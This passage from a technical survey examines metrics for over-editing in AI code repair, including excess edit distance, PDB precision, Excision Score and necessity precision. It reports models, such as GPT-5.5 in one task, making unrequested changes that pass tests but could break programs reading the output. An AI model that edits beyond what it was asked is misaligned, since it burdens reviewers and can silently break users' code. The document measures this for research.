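If a model solves m problems, and one has an excess code score of x while the rest score 0, the average and its standard error are both x/m. Several of Cassano and colleagues' averages for lazy instructions equal their standard errors: 0.04 ± 0.04 for StarCoder2-15b, 0.07 ± 0.07 for OctoCoder and 0.02 ± 0.02 for CodeLlama-Instruct-70b. Each probably comes almost entirely from one problem. If k problems had the same score and the rest had 0, the average would be about √k times its standard error. By this estimate, GPT-4's 0.15 ± 0.09 with descriptive instructions comes from about three problems with excess code, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's 0.47 ± 0.34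 from about two.

GPT-3.5-Turbo's average is three times GPT-4's, which is weak evidence of a real difference. If we treat the two scores as independent, the gap of 0.32 has a standard error of √(0.34² + 0.09²) = 0.35, so it is only about 0.9 standard errors. With the same spread of scores, a benchmark would need almost 500 tasks for a gap of this size to reach the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors. With lazy instructions, GPT-4 scored higher, at 0.14 ± 0.10 against 0.00 ± 0.00 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. The standard error of zero doesn't make that score certain, since GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 0.29 ± 0.27 on the same problems in the second evaluation.

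The other models are just as hard to separate. The main table has 19 models, or 171 pairs. With descriptive instructions, only four pairs differ in ExcessCode by more than 1.96 standard errors, and all four include DeepSeekCoder-Base-6.7b. If all 19 models produced the same amount of excess code, chance alone would make about eight or nine pairs (5%) differ that much. A paired comparison might find real differences, but it could use only the problems that both models solved.

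### Gemini 2.5 Pro: nearly every problem, but not every time

*Applying the Chinese Wall Reverse Engineering Technique* (Hanmongkolchai, July 2025) reports a pass@1 of 57.66% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on CanItEdit with descriptive instructions, which is lower than GPT-4's score from 2023. But Gemini's pass@20 was 94.29%, meaning it solved 99 of the 105 problems within 20 attempts. GPT-4 solved only 84 of the problems with 100 attempts at each, although at a different temperature.

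| System | pass@1 | pass@20 | Pass rate on problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.66% | 94.29% | 61% |
| phi4 | 54.71% | 73.33% | 75% |
| phi4 with Gemini's comments | 68.67% | 72.38% | 95% |

Gemini and phi4 look similar on pass@1 alone. Gemini is the better choice for a developer who has good tests and can ask several times, because it can solve 22 more problems. For a developer who takes the first answer, phi4 with Gemini's comments is the best of the three.

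Hanmongkolchai does not explain why Gemini was so inconsistent. The tests used the settings of CanItEdit's main evaluation, including its limit of 2,048 new tokens, and Gemini's service returned nothing when an answer reached that limit. This happened in 80 cases, which Hanmongkolchai reran with a limit of 100,000. If each case was one completion, the limit could explain fewer than a tenth of Gemini's roughly 890 failures, even if all 80 had counted as wrong.

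Gemini may sometimes have formatted its answers in a way the evaluation program couldn't use. phi4 did better with Gemini's comments than Gemini did alone, so Gemini may have worked out some edits that it failed to return in a usable form. Gemini also generates long reasoning before answering, and a small early difference could lead to a different edit even at a temperature of 0.2. Determining which explanation is right would require examining the failed completions.

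With comments, phi4 is consistent across completions partly because Gemini annotated each problem only once, and all 20 completions used that annotation. A helpful or misleading comment could therefore affect all 20 in the same way. A new set of annotations might give a different pass@1, and the variation among the 20 completions doesn't measure that difference.

Such inconsistency would show up in pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed, which Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) recommend and report next to pass@k in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. In the running example, 120 of the 190 pairs of completions contain two passes, so pass^2 is 0.63, against a pass@2 of 0.97. In one of their tests on SWE-bench Verified, the coding model DeepSWE-preview had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%.

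### Settings on newer models

Evaluators can no longer use CanItEdit's settings with every model. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends the default temperature of 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse results, particularly on complex reasoning tasks. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user posted an error showing that a request for a temperature of 0.1 had failed because the model supported only the default of 1. According to another thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, OpenAI's reasoning models generally accept neither temperature nor top-p, though GPT-5.2 accepts both when its reasoning is off.

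Anthropic has also removed these controls. Anthropic's *Release Notes* from 2025 tell developers to set either temperature or top-p, but not both. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 5 support neither, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* and its page on Claude 4.7. OpenRouter, which provides access to many companies' models, silently ignores any values set in a request to these two. An evaluator could request a temperature of 0.2, receive completions at the fixed setting, and report the temperature as 0.2.

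The default setting is the most relevant one for someone choosing a model, because most users get it. But using it makes comparisons with older results less reliable, since a higher temperature may account for part of any difference in either score. No controlled study has measured how the default affects excess code in recent models. In *Gemini 3.1 pro preview & temperature setting tooltip*, a post on Google's developer forum, one user complains, without giving measurements, that at temperature 1.0 the model changes "an endless amount of stuff" that nobody requested.

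Evaluators can still repeat a run when the sampling settings are fixed. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) had GPT-5 write test cases for 43 software requirements in three separate runs. The overall success rate was close to 96% each time, but the number of valid test cases changed between runs for ten requirements.

### Temperature 0

A model often produces different completions for the same prompt at temperature 0, even though decoding is then greedy and should give the same result every time. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural values in language models, describes a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs of a large open model at temperature 0 gave 80 different completions.

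The cause is that servers process requests in batches, and the size of a batch can slightly change the calculated probabilities. With software that removes this effect, all 1,000 completions were identical, but *GYROval* reports that such software reduces the server's speed by about a third. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured these shifts on several types of processor and found them negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1, but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. A shift can therefore reverse the order of two tokens that are almost tied, and everything the model writes afterwards may be different.

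Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much scores vary between runs. They tested three models, each with two agent programs and at two temperatures, and ran every combination ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Within a combination, the highest and lowest scores were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, and temperature 0 didn't reduce the spread. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. Results for a single edit to a short program should vary less, because an agent takes many more steps.

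*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports Bjarnason and colleagues' calculation that detecting a two-point gain in pass@1 takes about nine runs and a one-point gain about 36, since halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed. CanItEdit has about a fifth as many tasks as the benchmark they used, so it would need roughly five times as many runs if its results varied as much from run to run.

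Temperature 0 can also change the score. DeepSWE-preview, run with one of the agent programs, solved 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1.0 but only 20.4% at 0. Devstral-2 scored about the same at 0 as at its usual 0.2.

Even perfect repeatability would not make a score more precise. *GYROval* cites a warning from the researcher Evan Miller that lowering the temperature may only move the variance from the completions to the problems. In Miller's true-or-false example, a model's chances of answering correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1 at temperature 1, which gives a Var(p) of 1/12. At temperature 0, half of the chances are exactly 0 and half are exactly 1, and the variance triples to 1/4. If a model scored 63.3% on CanItEdit at temperature 0 and every rerun produced identical completions, the standard error would still be 4.7 points.

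## Excess measured against a known minimal repair

An evaluator can detect a rewrite like completion C by comparing it with the smallest edit that works, but for most requests nobody knows what that edit is. One solution is to introduce a small bug into a correct program. Undoing that change is a very small repair that is certain to work, and a model that changes much more than that has probably changed too much.

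Zhu and colleagues built 400 tasks this way from BigCodeBench, a collection of Python problems with reference solutions and tests. They automatically broke each solution by making one or two changes from a list of 14 kinds, such as swapping `<` for `<=`, shifting the end of a range by one, or flipping `True` to `False`. They kept a broken program only if it failed the original tests. The functions average about ten executable lines. Half of the repairs need to change only one token, and none affects more than two lines.

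### Excess edit distance

The *edit distance* between two pieces of code is the smallest number of tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. Zhu and colleagues first remove comments and differences in formatting. They then divide the edit distance by the number of tokens in the longer piece, which gives a value d between 0 and 1. The *excess edit distance* is

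```
d(model's version, broken code) − d(known repair, broken code)
```

A score of 0 means the model changed as much as the known repair does, and a higher score means it changed more.

For example, suppose someone breaks the original `average` function by changing the starting total from 0 to 1:

```python
def average(prices):
    total = 1
    for p in prices:
        total += p
    return total / len(prices)
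```

For `[2, 4]`, this returns 3.5 instead of 3. The body of the function has 18 tokens, not counting line breaks and indentation. Each of the following repairs makes the function return 3 again:

| Repair | Tokens edited | Tokens in the longer version | d | Excess edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the 1 back to 0 | 1 | 18 | 0.056 | 0 |
| Changes the 1 to 0 and adds B's type check | 15 | 32 | 0.469 | 0.413 |
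| Replaces the body with `return sum(prices) / len(prices)` | 12 | 18 | 0.667 | 0.611 |

ExcessCode would give the last repair a perfect 0, because its only new line runs. Excess edit distance also counts most of the other changes that coverage misses, such as renamed variables, but it does not count unrequested comments.

The type check involves more token edits than the rewrite but scores lower, because the edit count is divided by the length of the longer version, which the added code increases. The score therefore rises more and more slowly as a model adds code. A second check of the same length would raise the excess from 0.413 to 0.575. Adding code always raises this score, whereas a model can lower its ExcessCode by making its edit bigger.

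Dividing by length also hides the absolute size of an edit. *QiMeng-PRepair* (2026), which divides the number of modified lines by the length of the broken program, acknowledges this problem. Changing 1 line out of 3 gives the same ratio as changing 10 out of 30, but the second edit takes more work to review.

### Added cognitive complexity

An edit can be short and still make the code harder to follow. Zhu and colleagues therefore also report *added cognitive complexity*, based on a measure from the software company SonarSource. A function's cognitive complexity rises by one point for each loop or branch, with extra points when one is inside another. The added complexity is the score of the model's version minus that of the known repair.

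The correct `average` function has a cognitive complexity of 1 because of its loop. The type check adds a branch, so its added complexity is 1. A check inside the loop, like the filter in completion E, would add 2. The rewrite with `sum` removes the loop, so its added complexity is −1, which makes it look better than the known repair. Added cognitive complexity therefore helps find extra checks and special cases, but it can't show whether a model left the existing code alone.

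### What the models changed

Zhu and colleagues tested whether GPT-5.4's 60-line fix for a one-line bug was typical by giving the same function to 20 leading models, five times each. Among the models that passed every time, the median number of inserted lines ranged from 2 to 60, and the newest models didn't always make the smallest edits.

The full evaluation covers 50 settings, many of them the same model with and without extended reasoning. Each setting produced one completion per task. Excess edit distance and added complexity are averages over the repairs that passed. Some of the results with reasoning are:

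| Model | pass@1 | Excess edit distance | Added cognitive complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.912 | 0.075 | 0.11 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.863 | 0.097 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.858 | 0.145 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.823 | 0.299 | 1.02 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.723 | 0.395 | 2.31 |

GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort repaired more than four-fifths of the programs, but its average excess was four times that of Claude Opus 4.7. The averages cover about 329 tasks for GPT-5.5 and 365 for Opus, a difference too small to explain the fourfold gap.

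The four settings that used Claude Opus 4.6 or 4.7 had the four highest pass rates of the 50 and the four lowest excess scores, so their small edits didn't come with lower correctness. Within a single model, though, edit size only weakly predicts whether the edit works. *PreciseCoder* (Zhan, Chai and colleagues, 2026) sampled 16 repairs per task from two small Qwen models and found a correlation of only 0.13 to 0.14 between making a smaller edit and passing the tests. An evaluator therefore can't substitute one score for the other.

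To see what the largest edits contained, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label 530 passing repairs with an excess of at least 0.5. The repairs came from five models and an expanded set of 2,000 broken programs, and each could have several labels. About 64% added broad checks or fallbacks, and 63% solved the task again in a different way instead of fixing the fault. About 35% changed what the function returned or did, and 24% added features such as extra plots. Four other models labelled a sample of 500 repairs and mostly agreed with GPT-5.5, but they agreed only moderately on whether a function's outputs or effects had changed.

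Such a change can do harm. In one task, a function recorded processor usage in a file as separate lines. GPT-5.5 fixed the bugs but also made the function write a single JSON list at the end. The tests passed, but any program that read the file line by line would probably have stopped working.

### Asking the model to keep the original code

The standard prompt in the study ends with "Fix and complete my function." Zhu and colleagues ran every setting again with a few more words, asking the model to "keep as much of the original code as possible". Averaged over the 50 settings, the results were:

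| | Standard prompt | With the request to keep the code |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 81.5% | 83.7% |
| Excess edit distance | 0.195 | 0.131 |

Added cognitive complexity fell by 26.6%. Excess edit distance fell in all 50 settings, and pass@1 rose in 40 of them. GPT-5.5's excess nearly halved, from 0.299 to 0.159, but was still more than twice Opus 4.7's excess under the standard prompt.

The gain in pass@1 was 2.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 3.1. That interval reflects differences between the 50 settings but doesn't account for the choice of tasks, and the settings aren't independent because many share a model. However, Zhu and colleagues found the same pattern in three models when they sampled eight completions for each of 100 tasks. Pass@1 probably rose because a model can't add bugs to code it leaves unchanged.

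The standard prompt may exaggerate how much models over-edit in normal use. A model could take the word "complete" as an invitation to add whatever the function seems to lack, and someone who only wants a bug fixed might not use it. The wording of the extra request matters too. Zhu and colleagues tried several versions on Qwen3-14B:

| Request | pass@1 | Excess edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 0.790 | 0.123 |
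| Keep as much of the original as possible | 0.803 | 0.074 |
| Find the bug, then fix it | 0.813 | 0.050 |
| Make the smallest possible patch | 0.808 | 0.035 |
| Change at most three lines | 0.793 | 0.024 |

The three-line limit worked because every known repair fits within it. On a larger task, the same limit could make a correct edit impossible. Excess scores differ so much between prompts that they are comparable only if the models received the same instructions.

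### Agreement with human reviewers

Three programmers with five to ten years of experience compared 100 pairs of passing repairs. Both repairs in a pair fixed the same program, and the programmers didn't know which models had written them or how they scored. They chose the repair that was easier to review and the one that was more faithful to the original code. The table shows how often each measure favoured the same repair as the majority:

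| Measure | Easier to review | More faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Excess edit distance | 94.8% | 96.9% |
| Added cognitive complexity | 72.7% | 69.2% |

These percentages leave out pairs where the programmers called a tie or reached no majority and, for complexity, pairs with equal scores. The study gives good support for using excess edit distance to decide which of two repairs to the same function disturbs it less. It doesn't test whether a score of 0.3 on one function is as bad as 0.3 on another.

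A high score also doesn't prove that a particular edit is excessive. In Zhu and colleagues' audit of high-excess repairs, 17 of the 96 clear cases (17.7%) were valid alternative fixes. This matters more for a tool that automatically rejects edits above some limit than for an average over hundreds of tasks. A single annotator did the audit, so the percentage is only a rough estimate.

### Edit-level precision and bug-level recall

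Edit distance counts necessary and needless changes alike and compares only the totals. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (PDB, 2026) instead identifies which of the model's lines helped fix the bugs.

The PDB researchers had GPT-5.1-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro insert bugs into correct Python programs, one line at a time, and kept the bugs that made the tests fail. They then combined up to four bugs in a program, at least three lines apart so that each would need its own fix. This produced 7,589 programs. They removed those that at least seven of nine models repaired perfectly, which left 5,751.

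The benchmark has two main scores:

- *Edit-level precision* is the share of the model's edited lines that were needed to fix the bugs.
- *Bug-level recall* is the share of the bugs that the model fixed.

The scoring program considers each bug separately. It finds the part of the model's edit that corresponds to the bug, applies the known repairs for all the other bugs, and runs the tests. If they pass, the model has fixed that bug. The program then looks for the smallest run of consecutive lines within that part of the edit that still passes. Only these lines count as needed:

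```
precision = (1 / lines edited) · Σ over fixed bugs of min(lines needed, lines in the known repair + ε)
```

The *tolerance*, ε, allows for fixes that are slightly longer than the known one, and is set to two lines per bug in the main set. Suppose the known repair changes one line, but the model's fix takes three lines and fails if any of them is missing. All three count, so the precision is 1. If the fix takes five necessary lines, only three count, and the precision is 3/5. Unnecessary lines lower the precision even when the fix is within the tolerance.

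In the broken `average` function, changing the 1 to 0 and adding the type check edits three lines. Only one of those edits is needed, so the precision is 1/3. The rewrite with `sum` deletes three lines and changes the fourth. Changing the `return` line alone would have passed the test, so the rewrite's precision is 1/4. Both repairs have a recall of 1.

The PDB researchers told all the models to make minimal edits. The results for five of the nine were:

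| Model | Unit-test pass rate | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 79.0% | 45.0% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.1% | 71.4% | 83.5% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 76.1% | 39.7% | 71.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.7% | 71.8% | 81.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 70.3% | 65.8% | 77.2% |

GPT-5.1-Codex passed more often than Qwen3-Coder, but a much smaller share of the lines it edited was needed. Precision partly measures correctness, because the average includes programs that fail the tests and a fix that doesn't work gets no credit. But failures alone can't explain GPT-5.1-Codex's low score, since even if all its failed programs had a precision of 0, the ones that passed would average only 52% (39.7% / 0.761).

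The rewriting also lowers recall. A program that passes has no bugs left that the tests can detect, so recall should be at least as high as the pass rate, but for GPT-5.1-Codex and DeepSeek it is lower. These models changed so much code that the scoring program often couldn't match their edits to the individual bugs.

The low precision scores partly reflect the removal of easy programs. On all 7,589 programs, GPT-5.1-Codex scored 50.3%, still the lowest of the nine models. Asking for minimal edits in the prompt had a larger effect, and it raised precision. On a sample of tasks without this request, Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision fell by 40 percentage points and GPT-5.1-Codex's dropped below 20%. Letting models revise their answers up to three times, with or without the test results, raised pass rates but generally not precision.

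Programmers with more than five years of Python experience also rated a sample of PDB repairs from 1 to 5 for how targeted they were. The ranking by precision correlated with their ratings at 0.72. The researchers then read repairs that had fixed every bug but lost points on precision. In two-thirds of these, the model had altered code that was already correct, and about 10% had redundant checks. In 1.9%, the model had found and fixed a real bug in the supposedly correct program, and lost points for it.

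Large edits may also be more likely to hide errors that the tests miss. The PDB study submitted 216 passing repairs to LeetCode, which has more thorough hidden tests, and LeetCode rejected four. Those four had an average precision of 0.25, compared with 0.45 for the others. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they are consistent with the SWE-bench examples in which an unnecessary change introduced a fault.

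Newer models do better but still over-edit. On a second PDB set, which has multi-line bugs and a tolerance of one line, GPT-5.5 passed 84.3% of the time with a precision of 60.9%. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 85.1% with a precision of 77.8%, and Claude Opus 4.7 had the same precision as Gemini but passed only 75.8%. GPT-5.5 edited more heavily than Opus 4.7 in both PDB and Zhu and colleagues' study, although the tasks, prompts and measures differ.

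In October 2026, Zhan and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 1,205 of PDB's single-line tasks. It passed 86.1% of them with a precision of 61.5%, and edited 4.1 lines per task on average. DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed 82.0% with a precision of 53.5%. Developers have since released newer models, so these figures don't show how much the current ones over-edit.

### Excision Score

Evaluators who have a reference edit but can't run tests can measure how similar the model's code is to the reference. But most of the text in both is copied from the original, so a model that changed nothing in a long file would score almost perfectly.

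Gruzinov, Sycheva and colleagues (2025), in *Excision Score*, propose removing the shared text first. Their method finds the longest sequence of tokens or lines that appears, in the same order, in the original, the reference and the model's version. It deletes that sequence from all three and compares what is left:

```
Excision Score = SARI(reference − L, model's version − L, original − L)
```

L is the shared sequence. SARI, a score from research on text simplification, averages how well the model's additions, deletions and unchanged parts match those of the reference, using runs of one to four tokens. It ranges from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

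For the broken `average` function, a repair that only changes the 1 to 0 shares 17 tokens with both the original and the reference. Removing them leaves `1` in the original and `0` in both the repair and the reference, so the repair matches the reference perfectly. If the model also adds the type check, its 14 extra tokens remain and lower the score. Returning the broken code unchanged scores 0.

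Gruzinov and colleagues measured how well Excision Score predicts whether an edit passes its tests. They collected three edits per problem from each of nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o. On HumanEvalFix, Excision Score correlated with passing at 0.643, compared with 0.572 for SARI without the removal step and about 0.51 for BLEU, a common measure of text similarity. When they added 2,000 to 3,000 random characters to the start of every program, BLEU's correlation fell to about 0.45, while Excision Score's stayed the same. The removal step is therefore especially useful when the file is long and the edit is small.

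On CanItEdit, however, Excision Score did not predict test results significantly better than the older measures. Gruzinov and colleagues suggest that this is because CanItEdit's edits are larger. The reference changes about 21% of the original code, compared with 5% in HumanEvalFix, and much of the change is new code. Because less text is copied, removing it helps less.

Excision Score also measures more than excess. In the original running example, completion D adds the same six tokens as the reference edit A, except that it returns `None` instead of 0. Completion C works but replaces the loop that A keeps. Excision Score would be higher for D, which fails a test, than for C, which passes. A low score may mean that the edit is wrong, that it is too large, or that the model chose a different solution, and the score alone can't distinguish these cases. Even a correlation of 0.643 leaves more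 than half of the variation in test results unexplained, so the score can't replace tests where they exist.

### How far the known minimum reaches

Deliberately inserted bugs may differ from real ones. The PDB researchers considered simple mechanical changes, like those Zhu and colleagues use, but leading models scored at least 90% on both pass rate and precision in a pilot, so the researchers had language models write the bugs instead. They then asked experts to tell PDB's bugs from those in another benchmark, DebugBench. The experts were right 55% of the time, not significantly better than guessing. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* treats this as evidence that its bugs look natural, but elsewhere it describes DebugBench as synthetic too, so the result may show only that two kinds of artificial bug look alike.

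Evidence from real bugs is limited. Zhu and colleagues also tested small Qwen models on real bugs in Java projects, mainly to see whether training a model to make smaller edits carries over to them. Before that training, the 14-billion-parameter model over-edited here too, with an average excess of 0.105. But it repaired only 14.9% of the bugs, so the average may describe only the easiest ones.

The short programs in these benchmarks may make models look better than they are. In PDB, precision fell as programs got longer, and a ten-line function has little room for unrelated changes. A developer who asks for a one-line fix in a file of several hundred lines could see more needless edits than models make on these benchmarks.

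When a program is already correct, the smallest correct edit is no edit. Zhan and colleagues asked models to fix 1,512 such programs. GPT-5.6 Sol left 48.0% of them unchanged, and 9.3% of its answers failed the tests. The request implied a bug, so some of these edits reflect a misleading instruction. But developers do send such requests by mistake. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) found that agents changed the code in 35% to 65% of cases where the reported issue had already been resolved.

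Even a small bug can have several good repairs. Subtracting 1 from the total after the loop would also fix the fault in `average`. That repair would be odd but short, and PDB's matching step might not connect it with the known one. Among the passing PDB repairs with imperfect recall, 20% were minimal fixes that differed from the reference. In Gruzinov and colleagues' data on CanItEdit, 40% of the edits passed the tests but only 5% matched the reference exactly, so at least seven out of eight passing edits differed from it in some way. The mismatch alone doesn't show whether the difference was excess.

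The idea of a minimum is weakest when the request is for new behaviour. "Return 0 for an empty list" is about as simple as such a request can be, and A, the reference edit, adds six tokens. Another solution changes only the last line:

```python
    return total / len(prices) if prices else 0
```

This adds four tokens and passes both tests. Measured against A as the known minimum, its excess edit distance would be −0.07, so A is not the smallest edit. Many programmers would still prefer A because it makes the special case easier to see.

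For a larger feature, the shortest version that passes the tests may be code nobody would want, with cryptic names and no error handling. Zhu and colleagues therefore limit their method to local repairs and exclude new features and restructuring. Only 35 of CanItEdit's 105 tasks, the corrective ones, are bug fixes. An evaluator could still measure how far a model's edit is from the reference on the other 70, but a positive score would only mean that the model's edit was larger than one particular programmer's.

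## Excess measured by removing parts of a patch

Without a known minimal edit to compare against, an evaluator can still check whether the model's own edit contains parts it doesn't need. The check works on any edit that passes its tests:

1. Split the edit into separate changes.
2. Undo one change and leave the others in place.
3. Rerun the tests. If they still pass, count the change as unneeded.
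4. Restore the change and repeat with the next one.

The idea goes back to delta debugging, which *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (Zeller and Hildebrandt, 2002) used to shrink an input that makes a program fail. Zeller calls the result *1-minimal* if removing any single part makes the failure disappear. By analogy, an edit is 1-minimal if undoing any one of its changes makes a test fail.

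### Necessity precision

*Necessity precision* is the share of an edit's changes that pass this check:

```
necessity precision = changes whose removal makes a test fail / all changes
```

Completion B adds a type check and the two lines that handle an empty list. Undoing the type check leaves completion A, which passes both tests. Undoing the empty-list handling brings back the division by zero, and a test fails. If we count these as two changes, only one of the two is needed, so B scores 0.5.

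The measure comes from *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, which Goel, Steenhoek and Hu of Microsoft published in November 2026. Their program automatically splits each edit into *units*. Each unbroken run of changed lines is one unit, but the program merges two runs if at most one unchanged line separates them. B's four new lines are consecutive, so they would form a single unit and B would get a perfect score.

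The table adds a completion, G, which handles the empty list twice. It has A's two lines at the top and ends with `return total / len(prices) if prices else 0`.

| Completion | ExcessCode | Necessity precision, split by hand | Necessity precision, split automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the two lines needed | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B: adds a type check | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| C: rewrites the body | 0 | 1 | 1 |
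| E: adds a filter in the loop | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| G: handles the empty list twice | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing parts of the patch detects the unneeded filter in E, which coverage missed because every line ran. It doesn't detect C's rewrite, because C's three lines depend on one another and so form a single unit, and removing that unit brings back the original fault. Any edit with only one unit scores 1 for the same reason, however large the unit is.

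G's score overstates its excess code. Either of its two changes is enough without the other, so undoing them one at a time makes both count as unneeded, although the edit fails if both are undone. The method can also understate excess. If a model renames a function in one place and updates the calls to it in another, undoing either change alone breaks the program, so both count as needed even though nobody asked for the new name.

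Pairs like G's two changes seem rare in practice. Goel and colleagues took the code units that a stricter version of their check had found unneeded and removed them all at once, and 6,710 of 6,724 patches still passed. They don't report how often linked changes like the rename hide excess.

### Agents and developers on the same tasks

Goel and colleagues applied the check to 7,660 successful runs of GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent, with 18 models. Of these runs, 6,728 were on SWE-bench Verified and 932 were on DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks, mostly new features, in five programming languages. They also graded the developers' own patches the same way, to measure how much human-written code the tests don't require.

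On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers did. Most of the difference came from tests. Outside test files the ratio was 1.09, and for code alone, without documentation, comments or configuration, it was 0.86.

The comparison counts tests written by the agent but not those written by the developer. As Wang and colleagues explain, SWE-bench keeps the developers' changes to test files in a separate patch. An agent that writes a test for its fix therefore appears to add more code than a developer who did the same.

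| | SWE-bench Verified | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity precision of agents' code | 0.887 | 0.797 |
| Necessity precision of developers' code | 0.864 | 0.785 |
| Tests, as a share of agents' extra edits | 61% | 26% |
| Code, as a share of agents' extra edits | 21% | 58% |

"Extra edits" here means the units that aren't needed to pass the task tests, plus the agents' edits to tests. SWE-bench restores its own test files before grading, so removing an agent's test can't affect the result. The study reports these test edits separately.

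Many of the added tests were useful. Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 small bugs in the patched code of 271 tasks. The agents' tests caught 68.1% of them, while the tests already in the same files caught 45.6% and the benchmark's tests caught 77.1%. The agents' tests also caught 22.7% of the bugs that the benchmark's tests missed. A reviewer might want such tests, so counting them as excess would be hard to justify.

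The agents averaged 0.887 for code, which means that about 11% of the code units in a typical patch were unneeded by this check. On SWE-bench Verified, 11 of the 18 models scored significantly higher than the developers, and four showed no clear difference. The other three, all Gemini Flash models, scored lower.

Patches with a single code unit raise all these averages because they score 1 automatically. They make up half of the developers' patches, 62% of Claude Sonnet 5's and 39% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's. Among patches with more than one unit, developers averaged 0.729 and agents about 0.75. Leaving out single-unit patches hardly changed the ranking of the models, so those patches don't explain the differences between models.

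### What counts as needed

The agents' lead depends on which oracle is used to judge whether a change was needed. With the task tests alone as the oracle, 434 of the developers' 1,317 code units (33%) count as unneeded. Developers do write some unnecessary code, but a third is implausibly high for patches that the projects accepted, so many of these units must do something the tests don't check. The problem is worse on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of tasks, where less than half of the developers' code is needed to pass the tests.

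Goel and colleagues therefore built a stronger oracle, modelled on PatchDiff. For each code unit that the tests didn't need, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote short scripts that call the changed code and print the results. The researchers ran these scripts on the full patch, on the patch without the unit, and on the developers' version. They probed 3,559 of the agents' unneeded units this way:

| Effect of removing the unit | Units | Share |
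|---|---|---|
| Behaviour changes, and the developers' version behaves like the full patch | 1,263 | 35.5% |
| Behaviour changes, and the developers' version behaves like the patch without the unit | 1,586 | 44.6% |
| Behaviour changes, with mixed results or no match | 302 | 8.5% |
| No difference found | 408 | 11.5% |

In all, 89% of the units changed behaviour. A reviewer can't dismiss them as harmless, since they may, for example, raise an error where the original code returned a value. The percentage depends somewhat on which model writes the scripts. On a sample of 388 units, Claude Opus 5.5 found a change in 81% and GPT-6.1 Sol in 89%.

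The stronger oracle counts a unit as needed if removing it makes the task tests fail or takes away behaviour that the developers' version also has. This reclassifies the 1,263 units in the top row as needed. It does the same for most of the developers' own units that had counted as unneeded, and the paper reports that 3% remain. That figure matches the average per patch, whereas the 33% pools all units. Pooling all units again leaves 71 unneeded, or about 5%.

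The agents' lead then turns into a deficit:

| A code unit counts as needed if removing it... | Agents | Developers | Agents' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| fails the task tests | 0.887 | 0.864 | +2.3 points |
| fails the task tests or removes behaviour the developers' version has | 0.925 | 0.970 | −4.5 points |
| fails the task tests or changes behaviour in any way | 0.978 | 0.970 | +0.8 points |

The stronger oracle favours developers because it compares their patch with itself, so any developer unit that changes behaviour counts as needed. An agent's unit that changes behaviour counts as needed only if the developers happened to choose the same behaviour. The last row removes this advantage, but it also counts any unrequested feature that does something as needed.

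Whether B's type check counts as excess depends on the standard. Removing the check changes what happens when `average` receives a tuple. If A is the developers' version, the check is unneeded under the stronger oracle because A accepts tuples. Under the loosest standard, the check is needed and B is as good as A.

The results therefore can't settle whether agents over-edit more than developers, but they do show that agents often add behaviour the developers left out. The 1,586 units in the probe results are about a tenth of all the code units the agents wrote. Some may be sensible precautions, and no human reviewers have judged them yet.

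### Patch size against developers' patches

Comparing the size of an agent's patch with the developers' takes much less work because it requires no tests. *Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for 28 systems from the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard of November 2025. Every system's successful patches were larger on average than the developers', and the median system changed 121.78% more lines.

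This is similar to the ratio of 2.33 in the Microsoft study, but tests can't be the main cause here. In the median system, only seven successful patches edited tests or scripts for reproducing the bug. Trae, one of the top systems, made no such edits and still changed almost twice as many lines as the developers. The median system also added 44% more branching than the developers, by a standard measure of the number of paths through a program.

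In a few systems, though, leftover files dominated the results. Zai's patches were more than 150 times as large as the developers', and 320 of its 341 successful patches included tests or reproduction scripts.

The two studies also combine tasks differently. Luo and colleagues calculate a ratio for each task and then average the ratios, while the Microsoft study's 0.86 for code comes from adding up the lines over all tasks before dividing. Suppose an agent changes five lines where the developers changed one, and 45 lines where they changed 50. The average ratio is 2.95, even though the agent changed 50 lines in total and the developers changed 51. Averaging ratios gives a lot of weight to tiny fixes, where a few extra lines can multiply the size of the patch. The models in the Microsoft study are also newer, so we can't tell how much of the difference between the two results reflects better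 models.

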